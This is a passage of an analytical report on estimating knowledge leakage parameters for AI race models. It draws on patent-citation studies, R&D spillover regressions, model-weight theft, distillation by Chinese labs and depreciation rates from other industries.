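Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005) objected that the technology classes were too broad. With finer classes, they found no clustering within the United States, but the difference between countries remained. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* repeats the comparison for patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006, using several measures of technological closeness, and finds that clustering grew after the 1980s. These findings are a reason to give a foreign follower a lower leakage parameter than a domestic one, but neither the 70 percent nor the 10-point difference measures the fraction of knowledge that leaks.

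Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000), in *The Meaning of Patent Citations*, asked inventors what they had learned from the patents they cited and, as a placebo, from similar patents they had not cited. About half of the citations did not correspond to any knowledge the inventors had received, about a quarter reflected a fairly clear spillover, and the rest were uncertain. Inventors had still learned more from the cited patents than from the placebos, so citations are a real but noisy signal of spillovers.

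The noise can distort comparisons between countries as well as totals. Suppose a follower makes 67 citations to country A and 33 to country B, and half of the 100 reflect no knowledge flow. If those 50 are split between the countries in the same proportion as all the citations, A still supplies about twice as much knowledge as B. If they are split evenly, 42 real citations to A and 8 to B remain, so A supplies about five times as much.

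### How fast ideas spread and age

Caballero and Jaffe separate the time inventors take to learn of an idea from the time the idea takes to become outdated. In their model, the chance that a new invention uses an older idea is

p × (1 − e^(−rt)) × e^(−bn)

Here t is the age of the older idea in years, and n is the number of ideas that have appeared since. The rate r sets how fast news of an idea spreads, and b sets how much each new idea makes older ones obsolete. The potency of the older idea, p, is how useful it is to later inventors. Caballero and Jaffe write p, b and r as δ, β and γ. A modeller could easily mistake these symbols for a catch-up rate and a spillover coefficient.

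They fitted this function to a random 1 percent sample of patents granted in the United States between 1975 and 1992, containing 12,592 patents with 81,777 citations. The spreading rate was 0.7 to 0.8 a year, so inventors take between one and two years on average to learn of an idea. Ideas lost an average of about 7 percent of their usefulness a year over the century, and this rate rose from 3 percent at the start of the century to between 10 and 12 percent in 1990. The model fitted much better when ideas aged with the number of new inventions instead of with the passing of years.

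On average, citations in the sample were to patents 16 years old, though the most common age was about three years. A simple version of the function, in which ideas spread at a rate of 0.82 a year and become obsolete at 0.074 a year, predicts much the same pattern, with a peak at three years and an average of nearly 15. The average is long because ideas become obsolete slowly, so a modeller who read it as the time knowledge takes to reach a rival would overstate that time more than tenfold.

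Leakage matters less in a fast-moving field, because ideas age faster when the pace of invention rises but don't necessarily spread faster. With a constant pace of invention, inventors know a fraction r/(r + B) of the ideas that are still useful, where r is the yearly rate at which ideas spread and B is the yearly rate at which they age. With r = 0.7 and B = 0.07, that fraction is 91 percent. If inventions came ten times as fast and news of them spread no faster, it would be 50 percent. AI researchers probably hear of new work sooner than the inventors in the sample did, so the drop may be smaller for AI.

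### What carries over to a race model

The spreading rate r describes how soon people hear of an idea already on the public record, but someone who has heard of an idea may still be far from able to use it. So r differs from a catch-up rate (δ), although both are fractions per unit of time and r's value of 0.7 a year, or 0.058 a month, is within a factor of two of Gan's 0.106. The firms in Caballero and Jaffe's model also have no private stocks of knowledge, whereas a leading AI lab may owe much of its lead to secrets.

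Citation rates also don't measure how much knowledge was passed on. They can show whether one period's ideas were more potent than another's, but not how potent either was in absolute terms. Patents granted in 1975 made an average of 5.0 citations, and those granted in 1992 made 7.6. Caballero and Jaffe attribute the rise mainly to changes in citation practice, including computer searches. A modeller who treated each citation as a fixed amount of knowledge would conclude that leakage had grown by about half.

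Ratios of citation rates are safer to convert than the rates themselves. Jaffe and Trajtenberg (1999), in *International Knowledge Flows*, found that inventors in the same country were typically 30 to 80 percent more likely to cite each other than inventors in different countries, and that they did so sooner. If a modeller uses a δ of 0.2 a month between domestic rivals, dividing it by 1.3 to 1.8 gives an estimate of 0.11 to 0.15 for a foreign rival. This assumes that a foreign citation carries as much capability as a domestic one and is no less likely to reflect a transfer of knowledge.

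### AI patents in the United States and China

Citations also show which way knowledge flows. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify AI patents, and found 876,668 among patents granted in the United States from 1976 to 2023 and 651,630 among those granted in China from 2010 to 2023. China has overtaken the United States in AI patents per year, but Chinese AI inventors still rely more on American frontier knowledge than Americans do on Chinese knowledge. American inventors cite Chinese patents more heavily outside the core fields of AI.

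A race model that uses the same β in both directions leaves out this asymmetry. A one-way δ, understood as the follower's net advantage, represents it better. The measured asymmetry depends on how the modeller counts citations, because a country with more patents will attract more citations even if its knowledge is no more useful. The modeller should therefore divide citation counts by the number of patents available to cite, as Caballero and Jaffe do when comparing different years.

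The definition of an AI patent also matters. Fang and colleagues calculate that only 40.5 percent of the patents labelled as AI in the US patent office's dataset concern AI, and that the dataset misses 62.5 percent of AI patents. Their own method misses 8.7 percent of AI patents, and 97.0 percent of its AI labels are correct. Citation studies that used the patent office's labels may have measured flows of other kinds of knowledge.

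Even perfect labels would miss most of what frontier labs try to protect. Patenting an invention makes it public, so a lab that relies on secrecy doesn't file a patent. Papers can leave out protected information too. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, and gave competition as one of the reasons. Fang and colleagues list IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon in the United States, and Tencent, Baidu and Huawei in China, among the leading patent holders, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Moonshot. The largest patent subfields in both countries are planning, vision and hardware.

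Patents are also slow to appear, because patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, almost three times the 6.5-month lag between American and Chinese developers. The data end with patents granted in 2023, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. A follower that distils a rival's model, hires its staff or steals its weights does not have to cite anything. If labs publish less and followers distil more, citations will fall even as leakage grows.

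### What a spillover regression estimates

Regressions estimate the effect of leakage on what firms produce, so they don't need a written record of the leakage itself. The result is usually an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. The best-known estimates come from *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013), which uses panel data on American companies.

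For each company, the study adds up other companies' research and development (R&D) in two ways. One pool gives more weight to companies with similar patents, and the other to companies that sell in the same markets. This lets the study estimate separately how much a company learns from its rivals and how much business it loses to them. Only the learning is leakage. Race models normally represent competition separately, so using the net effect as the leakage parameter would count competition twice.

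Companies in the same field may also spend more on research and become more productive together because of a shared opportunity, such as better computer chips, even if nothing leaks between them. To rule this out, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives. Companies whose research becomes cheaper through a tax credit do more of it for a reason unrelated to new opportunities. If technologically similar companies then become more productive, spillovers are the likely cause.

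In their main estimates, a firm's output rises by 0.191 percent when the technology pool grows by 1 percent, and by 0.043 percent when its own R&D grows by 1 percent. They conclude that research is worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found spillovers about as large as in the mid-1980s, with an increase during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004. The estimates therefore seem fairly stable over time, though they cover ordinary companies and measure sales rather than capability.

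### From an elasticity to β

A technology elasticity of 0.191 does not mean that β is 0.191. In the effort form, a firm's output depends on x + βP, where x is its own R&D and P is the pool of other firms' R&D. Raising x by 1 percent adds 0.01x to this total, and raising P by 1 percent adds 0.01βP. If γ is the elasticity for own R&D and σ the elasticity for the pool, then σ/γ must equal βP/x, which gives

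β = (σ/γ) × (x/P)

The table applies this formula to two pairs of elasticities, one invented for easy arithmetic and one from Bloom and colleagues. The pool sizes are also invented.

| Pool relative to own R&D | β if γ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 | β if γ = 0.043 and σ = 0.191 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (one equal rival) | 2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

With the invented elasticities, β is 0.04 when the pool is fifty times the firm's own R&D and 2 when the pool is one equal rival. A β of 2 would mean the firm benefits from twice as much research as its rival carried out, which most race models don't allow. This value is wrong because it combines an elasticity estimated from a large pool with the pool size of a two-firm race. The ratio x/P has to come from the regression's own sample. If that pool consisted of fifty firms the same size as the follower, each passed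 on 4 percent of its effort, and a race against one such firm should use a β of 0.04.

The value may need adjusting for how similar the firms are. Bloom and colleagues weight the pool by similarity, so β applies in full only to a firm with the same mix of patents, and a firm half as similar passes on half as much. Frontier AI labs do more similar work than most pairs of companies, so the full value is a sensible starting point for them, although their patents are a poor guide to how similar they are.

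If results spill over instead of effort, β also depends on how the pool is divided among firms. With square-root returns and the invented elasticities, fifty equal rivals again give a β of 0.04. A single rival fifty times as large gives a β of 0.28, because diminishing returns make its results only about seven times the smaller firm's.

The conversion is least reliable for followers that do little research of their own. Regressions like these usually assume the same elasticities for firms of every size, which implies that a firm with no R&D gets nothing from the pool. In the effort form, the same firm still receives βP. The two forms agree only near the R&D levels used to set x/P, and a follower that mostly copies may be far from those levels.

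The share of the total x + βP that comes from other firms is σ/(γ + σ), regardless of the size of the pool. With Bloom and colleagues' elasticities, this share is 82 percent, almost the same as the 81 percent diffusion share that Gan derives from a lag and a catch-up time. The match is a coincidence, because the 82 percent covers research by all the other companies in the pool, weighted by similarity, while Gan's figure covers one leader. If the leader accounts for a tenth of the pool, it contributes about 8 percent of the total. In a model with constant speeds, dividing each share by the 6.5-month lag gives a δ of 0.13 a month if the leader is the whole pool, and 0.013 if it is a tenth.

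## Representing theft and distillation as transfers of capability

A catch-up rate (δ) closes a little of the gap every month, which is a poor description of a theft of model weights. Such thefts are rare and sudden, and a single one can wipe out most of a lead. A better model has thefts arriving at random, at an average rate of μ a year, with each theft closing a share s of whatever gap exists at the time. (This μ has nothing to do with the maximum capability in Armstrong and colleagues' model.)

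### Two leaks with the same average

Suppose that μ is 0.2, or one theft every five years on average, that s is 0.8, and that neither developer makes any other progress. The average share of the gap that remains after t years is e^(−μst). After three years that is e^(−0.48), or 62 percent. Smooth leakage at 0.16 a year, which is μ times s, leaves the same 62 percent. But under theft, no single future looks like the average:

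| Thefts in three years | Probability | Share of the gap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 100% |
| One | 33% | 20% |
| Two or more | 12% | 4% or less |

There is a 55 percent chance that nothing has changed and a 45 percent chance that at most a fifth of the gap remains.

Results proportional to the gap depend only on its average. If precautions rise in proportion to the gap and never reach their ceiling, theft and smooth leakage give the same average level of precaution. The average gap is also the same in both cases if the developers move at constant speeds and the follower never overtakes. A modeller who wants only the average can therefore set δ to 0.16 a year and ignore the thefts.

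Results that involve a threshold depend on the spread of possible gaps. Suppose the leader's initial gap would allow a ten-month pause, and the possible pause shrinks in proportion to the gap. After three years of smooth leakage, the leader can safely plan a six-month pause. Under theft, the possible pause still averages 6.2 months, but a six-month plan fails in the 45 percent of cases where the follower needs two months or less to catch up.

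Another possible threshold is the lead needed to dominate rivals, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* may be many steps rather than a slight advantage. If the leader needs half of its present gap, smooth leakage keeps it above the threshold for more than four years, while theft gives it a 45 percent chance of falling below within three. If it needs 70 percent, smooth leakage is certain to take it below the threshold in a little over two years, while theft leaves it a 55 percent chance of still being above after three. Modelling theft as a smooth rate can therefore make a lead look either safer or more fragile than it is.

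Theft is also hard to detect from the history of a lag. If the follower's own research runs at 90 percent of the leader's speed and the only leakage is theft at these rates, the lag averages 7.5 months in the long run. But between thefts it grows by 1.2 months a year, and a modeller who fitted δ to those years would find no leakage. A sudden drop doesn't prove theft either, because any release after a long wait can cause one. Kimi K3 cut the Chinese lag from 7.1 to 4.4 months in a day.

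The absence of known thefts also constrains μ only weakly. At one theft a year, three years without any would still happen 5 percent of the time. If companies notice only half of all thefts, three years without a known theft would be equally likely at two thefts a year. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood 2026) cites a report that company insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights, but that is second-hand opinion. For now, any value of μ is a judgement, and the modeller should label it as one.

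### Weights and methods

A thief can take a finished model or the methods for making one. Stolen weights raise the follower to a fixed level of capability, which falls further behind as the frontier advances. Stolen methods speed up the follower's research without immediately raising its capability, so they belong in the own-research speed (a) rather than in s.

Mahmood's one confirmed case from the AI industry involves the theft of methods. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google in 2022 and 2023. Ding had boasted of his experience with Google's large computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Representing this theft as a jump in capability in a race model would be wrong, because nobody gained a working AI model on the day the documents left Google.

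The next table compares the effects. The leader gains 2 points a month, the follower gains 1 from its own research, and the gap starts at 12 points. Stealing weights closes 80 percent of the gap. Stealing methods raises the follower's own speed from 1 to 1.5 points a month.

| Months after the theft | Gap with no theft | Weights, follower can build on them | Weights, follower can only use them | Methods |
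|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 6 | 18 | 8.4 | 14.4 | 15 |
| 12 | 24 | 14.4 | 24 | 18 |
| 24 | 36 | 26.4 | 36 | 24 |

The two columns for weights differ because, under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's condition, a thief can catch up only if it is skilled at both using the model and improving it. A follower that can improve the stolen model keeps its 9.6-point gain permanently, while one that can only run the model has none of it left after 9.6 months, when its own research reaches the stolen model's level. The usual formula, in which G becomes (1 − s)G and the race continues as before, assumes that the follower can build on what it took.

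After about 19 months, stolen methods provide a larger gain than stolen weights. But methods, like weights, become outdated. If the leader's new discoveries made the stolen methods useless after a year, they would add 6 points in total and never match the gain from the weights. Methods also take time to produce a gain. Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly knew how to copy a rival's innovations would need a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader would move further ahead.

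### What the thief still needs

Running a frontier model for many users, or training its successor, takes a lot of computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. How much a gap like this lowers s depends on what the race model's capability scale measures. If it measures only what a developer's best AI model can do on a test, s is close to 1 for a thief with enough chips to run one copy.

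If the scale measures how fast a developer can do research with its AI, a perfect theft closes only part of the gap. Suppose research output equals model quality times the square root of compute, and the leader has a tenfold advantage in both model quality and compute. Its research output is then about 32 times larger. On a logarithmic scale, the model accounts for two thirds of that advantage and compute for the rest, so s is at most 0.67. If the thief's engineers can get only a fivefold improvement out of the stolen model instead of tenfold, s falls to 0.47.

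Lack of skill can also make a theft fail completely, and in that case the lack of skill should lower μ instead of s. In the example, halving either one leaves an average of 79 percent of the gap after three years. But the chance that the gap stays unchanged over those years rises from 55 to 74 percent if half of all thefts fail, and remains 55 percent if every theft works half as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI may supply some of the missing expertise, such as how to host a stolen model. A thief's s could therefore rise during the race.

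### Distillation as a steady flow

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, stresses that a company distilling a rival's model sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The follower can collect these answers continuously, so a catch-up rate fits distillation much better than theft. The follower can also switch quickly to a better teacher. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude release within a day, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026) from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that wants to protect the American lead.

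According to SCSP, Anthropic has attributed a total of more than 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies. Interconnects estimates that the exchanges of MiniMax and Moonshot alone came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For comparison, the American open model Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on a dataset of 20 billion tokens.

The volume of outputs a follower collects doesn't measure how much they help, however. Interconnects notes that outputs from some teachers unexpectedly make the student worse. It also notes that reinforcement learning requires the student's own attempts, not another model's, and that generating them takes most of the computing. Distillation therefore works best for a follower that has substantial compute. Under Gan's formula, which adds δG to the follower's own progress, a follower with no chips would gain as much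 from distillation as one with plenty.

To calculate how much capability distillation transfers, a modeller needs to know how good the student would have been without it. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a smaller student model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the student scored 62.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 71.5. Distillation closed 70 percent of the gap to R1 if the student would otherwise have scored 40 percent, but 43 percent of the gap if it would have scored 55.

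A Chinese lab without access to American models' outputs could still train on other data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, whose author works at Zyphra, a lab that also distils, argues that China has plenty of experts who could write equivalent training data, and that labs prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and less trouble. If that is right, cutting off American models would make training slower and more expensive for Chinese labs, but they would keep at least some of the capability they now get from distillation.

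A student's final score can also overstate s. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", which would put s below 1. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this no longer always holds and gives the hacking skills of Zhipu AI's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. But a student can match its teacher because of its own later training, so equal scores don't show that s is 1.

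### The claims of 2026

The projected American lead of 12 to 24 months comes from *2028* (2026) by Anthropic, which sells the models that rivals distil. Anthropic argues for measures against both distillation and China's evasion of chip controls, but doesn't say how much of the longer lead would come from each. There may be no single answer, because Anthropic also says that distillers need a minimum of compute. If so, tighter chip controls would also weaken distillation.

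Suppose that chip controls and an end to distillation would together add 11.5 months to the United States' present 6.5-month lead, bringing it to 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's range. If chip controls alone would add 8 months and ending distillation alone would add 7, then ending distillation would add only 3.5 months if chip controls came first. A race model that assigns a fixed number of months to distillation leaves out this interaction.

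Mahmood's report for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to the Trump administration, urges Congress to act against China. Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a few months. Mahmood finds this lag easier to explain by a cycle of distilling and releasing than by independent innovation, and so infers heavy distillation. Without distillation, Mahmood says, the American lead might be far larger than seven months.

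This inference is weak, because a steady lag is compatible with any diffusion share. Epoch AI's simpler explanation, offered only as a weak guess, is that the capability gap hasn't changed much because the ratio of American to Chinese compute hasn't. Mahmood replies in effect that China lacks the chips and the concentration of talent to keep up alone. That may be true, but smuggled or rented American chips, which are not leakage, would make up the same shortfall.

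In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory, calling distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development and saying that it "significantly" shortens their timelines. They base the first claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which again measure effort and not effect. Some details also need checking. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which didn't come out until August 2025. The agencies wrote the advisory to persuade American companies to tighten their defences, and "significantly" is too vague for a modeller to derive a parameter from.

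Other analysts doubt that distillation explains so much. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who favours shifting policy attention away from export controls, told a congressional committee that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent". Chan said the short lag probably reflects a mix of efficiency gains, smuggled chips, overseas computing and distillation. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also cites analysts who point to efficiency. Writing in Interconnects, an open-model developer who uses the same technique wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese labs achieve after pre-training, and doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect in months of lag.

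Sokhansanj says that nobody knows enough about how much distillation contributes, and notes that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet builds some of China's strongest models. SCSP accepts that benchmark data alone cannot separate the contribution of Chinese engineering from that of distillation. This admission has some credibility because SCSP's report argues for stronger protection against distillation, and a large estimate of its contribution would have helped that argument.

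### Measuring the effect

A training experiment would come closest to supplying the missing counterfactual. Researchers could take three copies of one base model and train the first on a frontier model's outputs, the second on outputs from the best open model, and the third on neither. They would then give all three the same reinforcement learning and test them on private questions. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, study the similar question of whether open-weight models already provide the same benefit.

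Suppose the frontier teacher scores 80, a student trained on its outputs scores 70, a student trained on an open model's outputs scores 65, and a student trained without distillation scores 50. Training on the frontier outputs closes two thirds of the gap to the teacher when measured from the student without distillation, and one third when measured from the student trained on the open model's outputs. One third is the right figure for modeling what would happen if the leader cut off access, as long as the open model didn't itself learn from the leader.

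Withheld models offer a real-world test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so rivals had little chance to distil it. Chinese developers should take unusually long to match it if their progress depends mainly on distillation, and about as long as usual if it depends mainly on compute. However, one model is a small sample, and Mythos Preview was a large jump that might have taken longer to match anyway.

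Researchers could also compare labs before and after an American company blocks them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs distil because they are short of good data, while labs inside big technology companies can get data from their parent companies' users. If a block raised the independent labs' lag from 6 to 9 months and the others' from 6 to 7, the 2-month difference between those increases would be an estimate of the block's effect. The comparison is complicated by Alibaba, which has the largest count in SCSP's report, 28.8 million exchanges, even though it is one of the big companies that should be distilling less.

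Events in late 2026 would be hard to interpret as a natural experiment on distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, attributes the pressure on Chinese labs to export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation, so a longer lag would have at least three possible causes. Distillation has also continued, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes it as a way to offset tighter chip controls. If labs distil more when chips are scarce, heavy distillation could coincide with slow progress and appear useless or harmful.

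Until someone runs a proper test, a modeller can start from Epoch AI's low-confidence guess that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a threefold saving raises it by 73 percent and a ninefold saving triples it. Distillation then accounts for 42 to 67 percent of the follower's progress. With constant speeds and a 6.5-month lag, δ is 0.065 to 0.10 a month, or about 0.8 to 1.2 a year. These values are probably too high, because the savings apply to training a given model, while MiniMax and Zhipu AI use most of their compute for experiments.

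Even at half those values, distillation would close the gap faster on average than a theft every five years, which would close it by an average of 0.16 a year. In a model that includes both, theft would therefore have little effect on the average gap but would account for most of the risk of suddenly losing the lead.

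## Using estimates from other industries

All estimates of what theft and distillation transfer in AI rest partly on a guess. Other industries have decades of data on how long technological advantages last, so a modeller may prefer to borrow a figure from them. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, does this in a model of whether an early lead in artificial general intelligence would last or fade. The report explains its parameter ranges, so a reader can trace the borrowed figure to its source.

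The model compares two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The gap in their technology changes over time according to

d(Δx)/dt = φ + λΔx + βΔz

Here Δx is the gap in technology quality, in logarithms, and Δz is the gap in how widely the two blocs use AI. The leader's head start, φ, begins to fade after 3 to 24 months. The β in this equation sets how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and is not a spillover coefficient.

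The convergence term, λ, acts as a leakage parameter. A negative λ shrinks the gap by a fixed share each year, much as a catch-up rate δ does, while a positive λ makes the gap grow faster as it widens, because better AI helps the leader build better AI. Sytsma lets λ range from −0.30 to 0.50 a year. If nothing else affected the gap, it would halve in 2.3 years at −0.30 and double in 1.4 years at 0.50. The simulations draw λ uniformly from this range, so a lead is self-reinforcing in about five of every eight draws.

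### Where the two ends of the range come from

For the convergent side, Sytsma bases the central value of −0.15 on a standard assumption in economics that 15 percent of research and development (R&D) capital becomes obsolete each year. The limit of −0.30 is twice that rate, to allow for AI spreading more quickly.

The divergent side comes from estimates of AI progress. Software improvements have recently been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, or 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automating AI research would make this four times as fast for the leader, adding 4.2 a year. Half of that counts towards technology quality, and a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after diffusion and imitation. Multiplying 4.2 by a half and a quarter gives 0.525, rounded to 0.50.

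The quarter is itself a leakage assumption, since it means three quarters of the leader's extra progress doesn't last as an advantage. Sytsma supports the half with evidence on how much of AI progress comes from algorithms, but cites nothing for the quarter. The upper limit would be 0.21 if a tenth stayed with the leader and 1.05 if half did.

The units also don't match. The 0.525 is the speed at which the leader pulls away, whereas λ is that speed divided by the present gap. The two are equal only when Δx is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For a leader 10 percent ahead, the calculation implies that the gap grows by about 0.5 a year, but a λ of 0.50 in the equation makes it grow by only 0.05.

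### What the 15 percent measures

R&D capital is the stock of knowledge that a firm has built up through research. Hall (2007), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, gives the usual formula:

K(this year) = (1 − d) × K(last year) + R

K is the stock, R is this year's research spending, and d is the depreciation rate. The economist Zvi Griliches settled on 15 percent for d, and most researchers kept it because other values made little difference to their results. If spending grows by 5 percent a year, the stock is about 5 times annual spending when d is 15 percent and 2.9 times when d is 30 percent. Changing d therefore multiplies all of a firm's yearly stocks by roughly the same factor, and a regression in logarithms can absorb that factor without changing the estimated effect of research.

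Economists could safely use 15 percent because their results hardly depended on it, so those results are not evidence that the figure is correct. The figure matters more in a race model, where changing λ from −0.15 to −0.30 halves the time a lead takes to fade.

Sytsma cites Bosworth and Jobome's *The Rate of Depreciation of Technological Knowledge* (2003) for the figure, but Bosworth and Jobome criticise studies that assume a constant rate and treat it as independent of what firms do. They argue that rival inventions and spillovers directly change the value of a stock of knowledge.

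Estimates of depreciation vary widely. Hall inferred it from American manufacturers' output and, separately, from their stock market value. *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2017) used inventors' estimates of revenue from a survey covering 2,259 Australian patent applications. *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2016) fitted a model of research investment to ten American industries. The last column of the table converts each percentage into the continuous rate used in race models.

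| Basis of the estimate | Depreciation per year | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Griliches's convention | 15% | 0.16 |
| Manufacturers' output | About zero | About 0 |
| Manufacturers' market value | 20 to 40% | 0.22 to 0.51 |
| Australian inventors' revenue, after the first two years | 1 to 5% | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Research investment, American car industry | 73.3% | 1.32 |

Even within one industry, estimates depend on the method. Li and Hall note that a British survey of how long car makers' research stays useful implies depreciation of about 40 percent a year, rather than 73 percent.

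None of these rates measures imitation alone. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe say that the depreciation they observe comes from "some unknown combination of imitation and obsolescence". If an invention's revenue falls from 100 to 85, rivals may have copied the invention, or somebody may have invented something better without learning from it.

The 15 percent also refers to money. *The Rate of Obsolescence Of Knowledge, Research Gestation Lags* estimates how fast the revenue a firm can earn from its knowledge decays, which it distinguishes from the decay of a machine's productivity. An AI model that loses half its revenue to a competitor can still do everything it could before. If a Chinese lab copied an American model in full and sold it only where the American company has no customers, leakage would be complete but the American company would lose no revenue.

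Obsolescence can still shrink a lead when nothing leaks. Suppose the leader's stock of knowledge is 120, the follower's is 100, and each adds 15 a year. With 15 percent depreciation, the follower stays at 100 while the leader falls to 117, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 17. That is the same 15 percent fall that a λ of −0.15 would produce. The borrowed figure may therefore be defensible as a convergence term, but not as a leakage parameter. A modeller who used it to estimate how much longer the lead would last with better security would get a positive answer, even though better security would not prolong the lead at all in this example.

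### Comparison with Gan's rate

Gan's catch-up rate of 10.6 percent a month is about 1.28 a year, over four times Sytsma's fastest convergence rate and more than eight times the 15 percent figure. If the leader made no progress and the follower did no research, 28 percent of the gap would remain after a year at Gan's rate, 74 percent at Sytsma's fastest and 86 percent at the 15 percent rate.

Gan fitted that rate to other people's judgements of the lag and the catch-up time, so the comparison doesn't show that Sytsma is wrong. The lag provides another check. With constant speeds, a rate of 0.15 a year and a four-month lag give a diffusion share of 5 percent, so the follower's own research must move at 95 percent of the leader's pace. The follower would catch up in 4.1 months if the leader stopped, and would fall only 1.2 months further behind in two years without leakage. At a rate of 0.30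 a year, the diffusion share is still only 10 percent.

The lag doesn't rule this out, but a modeller who combines the borrowed 15 percent with a four-month lag has taken a side in the dispute over distillation, perhaps without noticing.

One can reasonably defend Sytsma's range because the two models measure different gaps. Gan's is a gap in AI capability, while Sytsma's is a gap in technology that raises the output of every worker in an economy, human or artificial. Economies usually absorb new technology much more slowly than one laboratory learns from another.

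The defence works only in part. Sytsma's glossary equates technology quality with AI capability, and the upper limit of 0.50 comes from the speed of AI software progress. The model has a separate equation for deployment, with its own convergence rate based on how fast people adopted smartphones. A modeller who also sets λ low to account for economies' slow adoption of technology would count that effect twice.

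A better reason for some of the difference is that λ is a net figure, combining the follower's catching up with the leader's self-reinforcement, whereas Gan's δ covers only leakage. At the start of Gan's race, self-reinforcement would widen a six-month gap between two developers with equal compute at a rate of about 0.3 a year. Subtracting that from 1.28 leaves roughly 1.0, still more than three times Sytsma's fastest convergence.

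### Patents and the choice of industry

A modeller could try to improve on an economy-wide average by using an estimate from the industry most like AI. The best evidence on how industries differ is a survey that Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (2013) describe in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, a reprint of a 1987 paper. They asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business how firms protect innovations, and how much time and money it takes to duplicate a rival's.

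Typical answers varied widely between industries. But executives in the same industry also disagreed so much that the differences in imitation cost between industries were not statistically significant at the 1 percent level, though the differences in imitation time mostly were. An imitation time from a similar industry is therefore somewhat safer to use than an imitation cost.

Patents explain part of the variation. Levin and colleagues found that patents raised the cost of duplicating a new drug by 40% of the innovator's research cost, compared with 7% to 15% for major electronics products. In the effort form, where β is 1 minus the cost ratio, removing patents would add 0.40 to β for drugs but at most 0.15 for electronics. Since frontier labs rely mainly on secrecy rather than patents, drugs are a poor model for AI leakage.

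However, the survey found that guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery were expensive to duplicate even without effective patents, presumably because such complex products are hard to take apart and understand. Patents also affect depreciation less than they affect the cost of copying. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe estimate that patents slow the loss of revenue by only 1 to 2 percentage points a year, so adjusting the 15 percent figure for patents would barely change it.

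### Years or product generations

Differences in pace matter far more. Li and Hall cite a 2010 survey of American firms in which research took an average of 1.94 years to start contributing to profits, and four years in pharmaceuticals. R&D capital that depreciates at 15 percent a year loses 27 percent of its value in 1.94 years.

If leads in AI also fade by 27 percent per development cycle, but a cycle takes six months, the continuous rate is 0.63 a year instead of 0.16. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro in four months, and a cycle of that length gives 0.95. A three-month cycle gives 1.26, almost the same as Gan's rate. Pace alone could therefore account for the whole difference, though the match isn't evidence for Gan's rate, because the cycle length is an assumption.

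Full rescaling probably goes too far for leakage. Caballero and Jaffe found that ideas age with the number of new inventions, which is a good reason to rescale obsolescence. But leakage depends partly on things that need not speed up when AI progress does, such as how often researchers change jobs and how long it takes to build a data centre. A modeller should therefore treat the original rate and the fully rescaled rate as the ends of a range.

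### Chips, successes and secrecy

Imitators in older industries could often buy the equipment they needed, but executives surveyed by Levin and colleagues still typically thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. In AI, chip controls also limit imitators, and money alone may not overcome them. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, but only 4.4 months if it had the leader's compute. A rate estimated from well-equipped imitators is therefore likely to be too high for a follower short of chips. Sytsma's model can't correct for this by itself, because in it hardware affects technology only through deployment and doesn't change λ.

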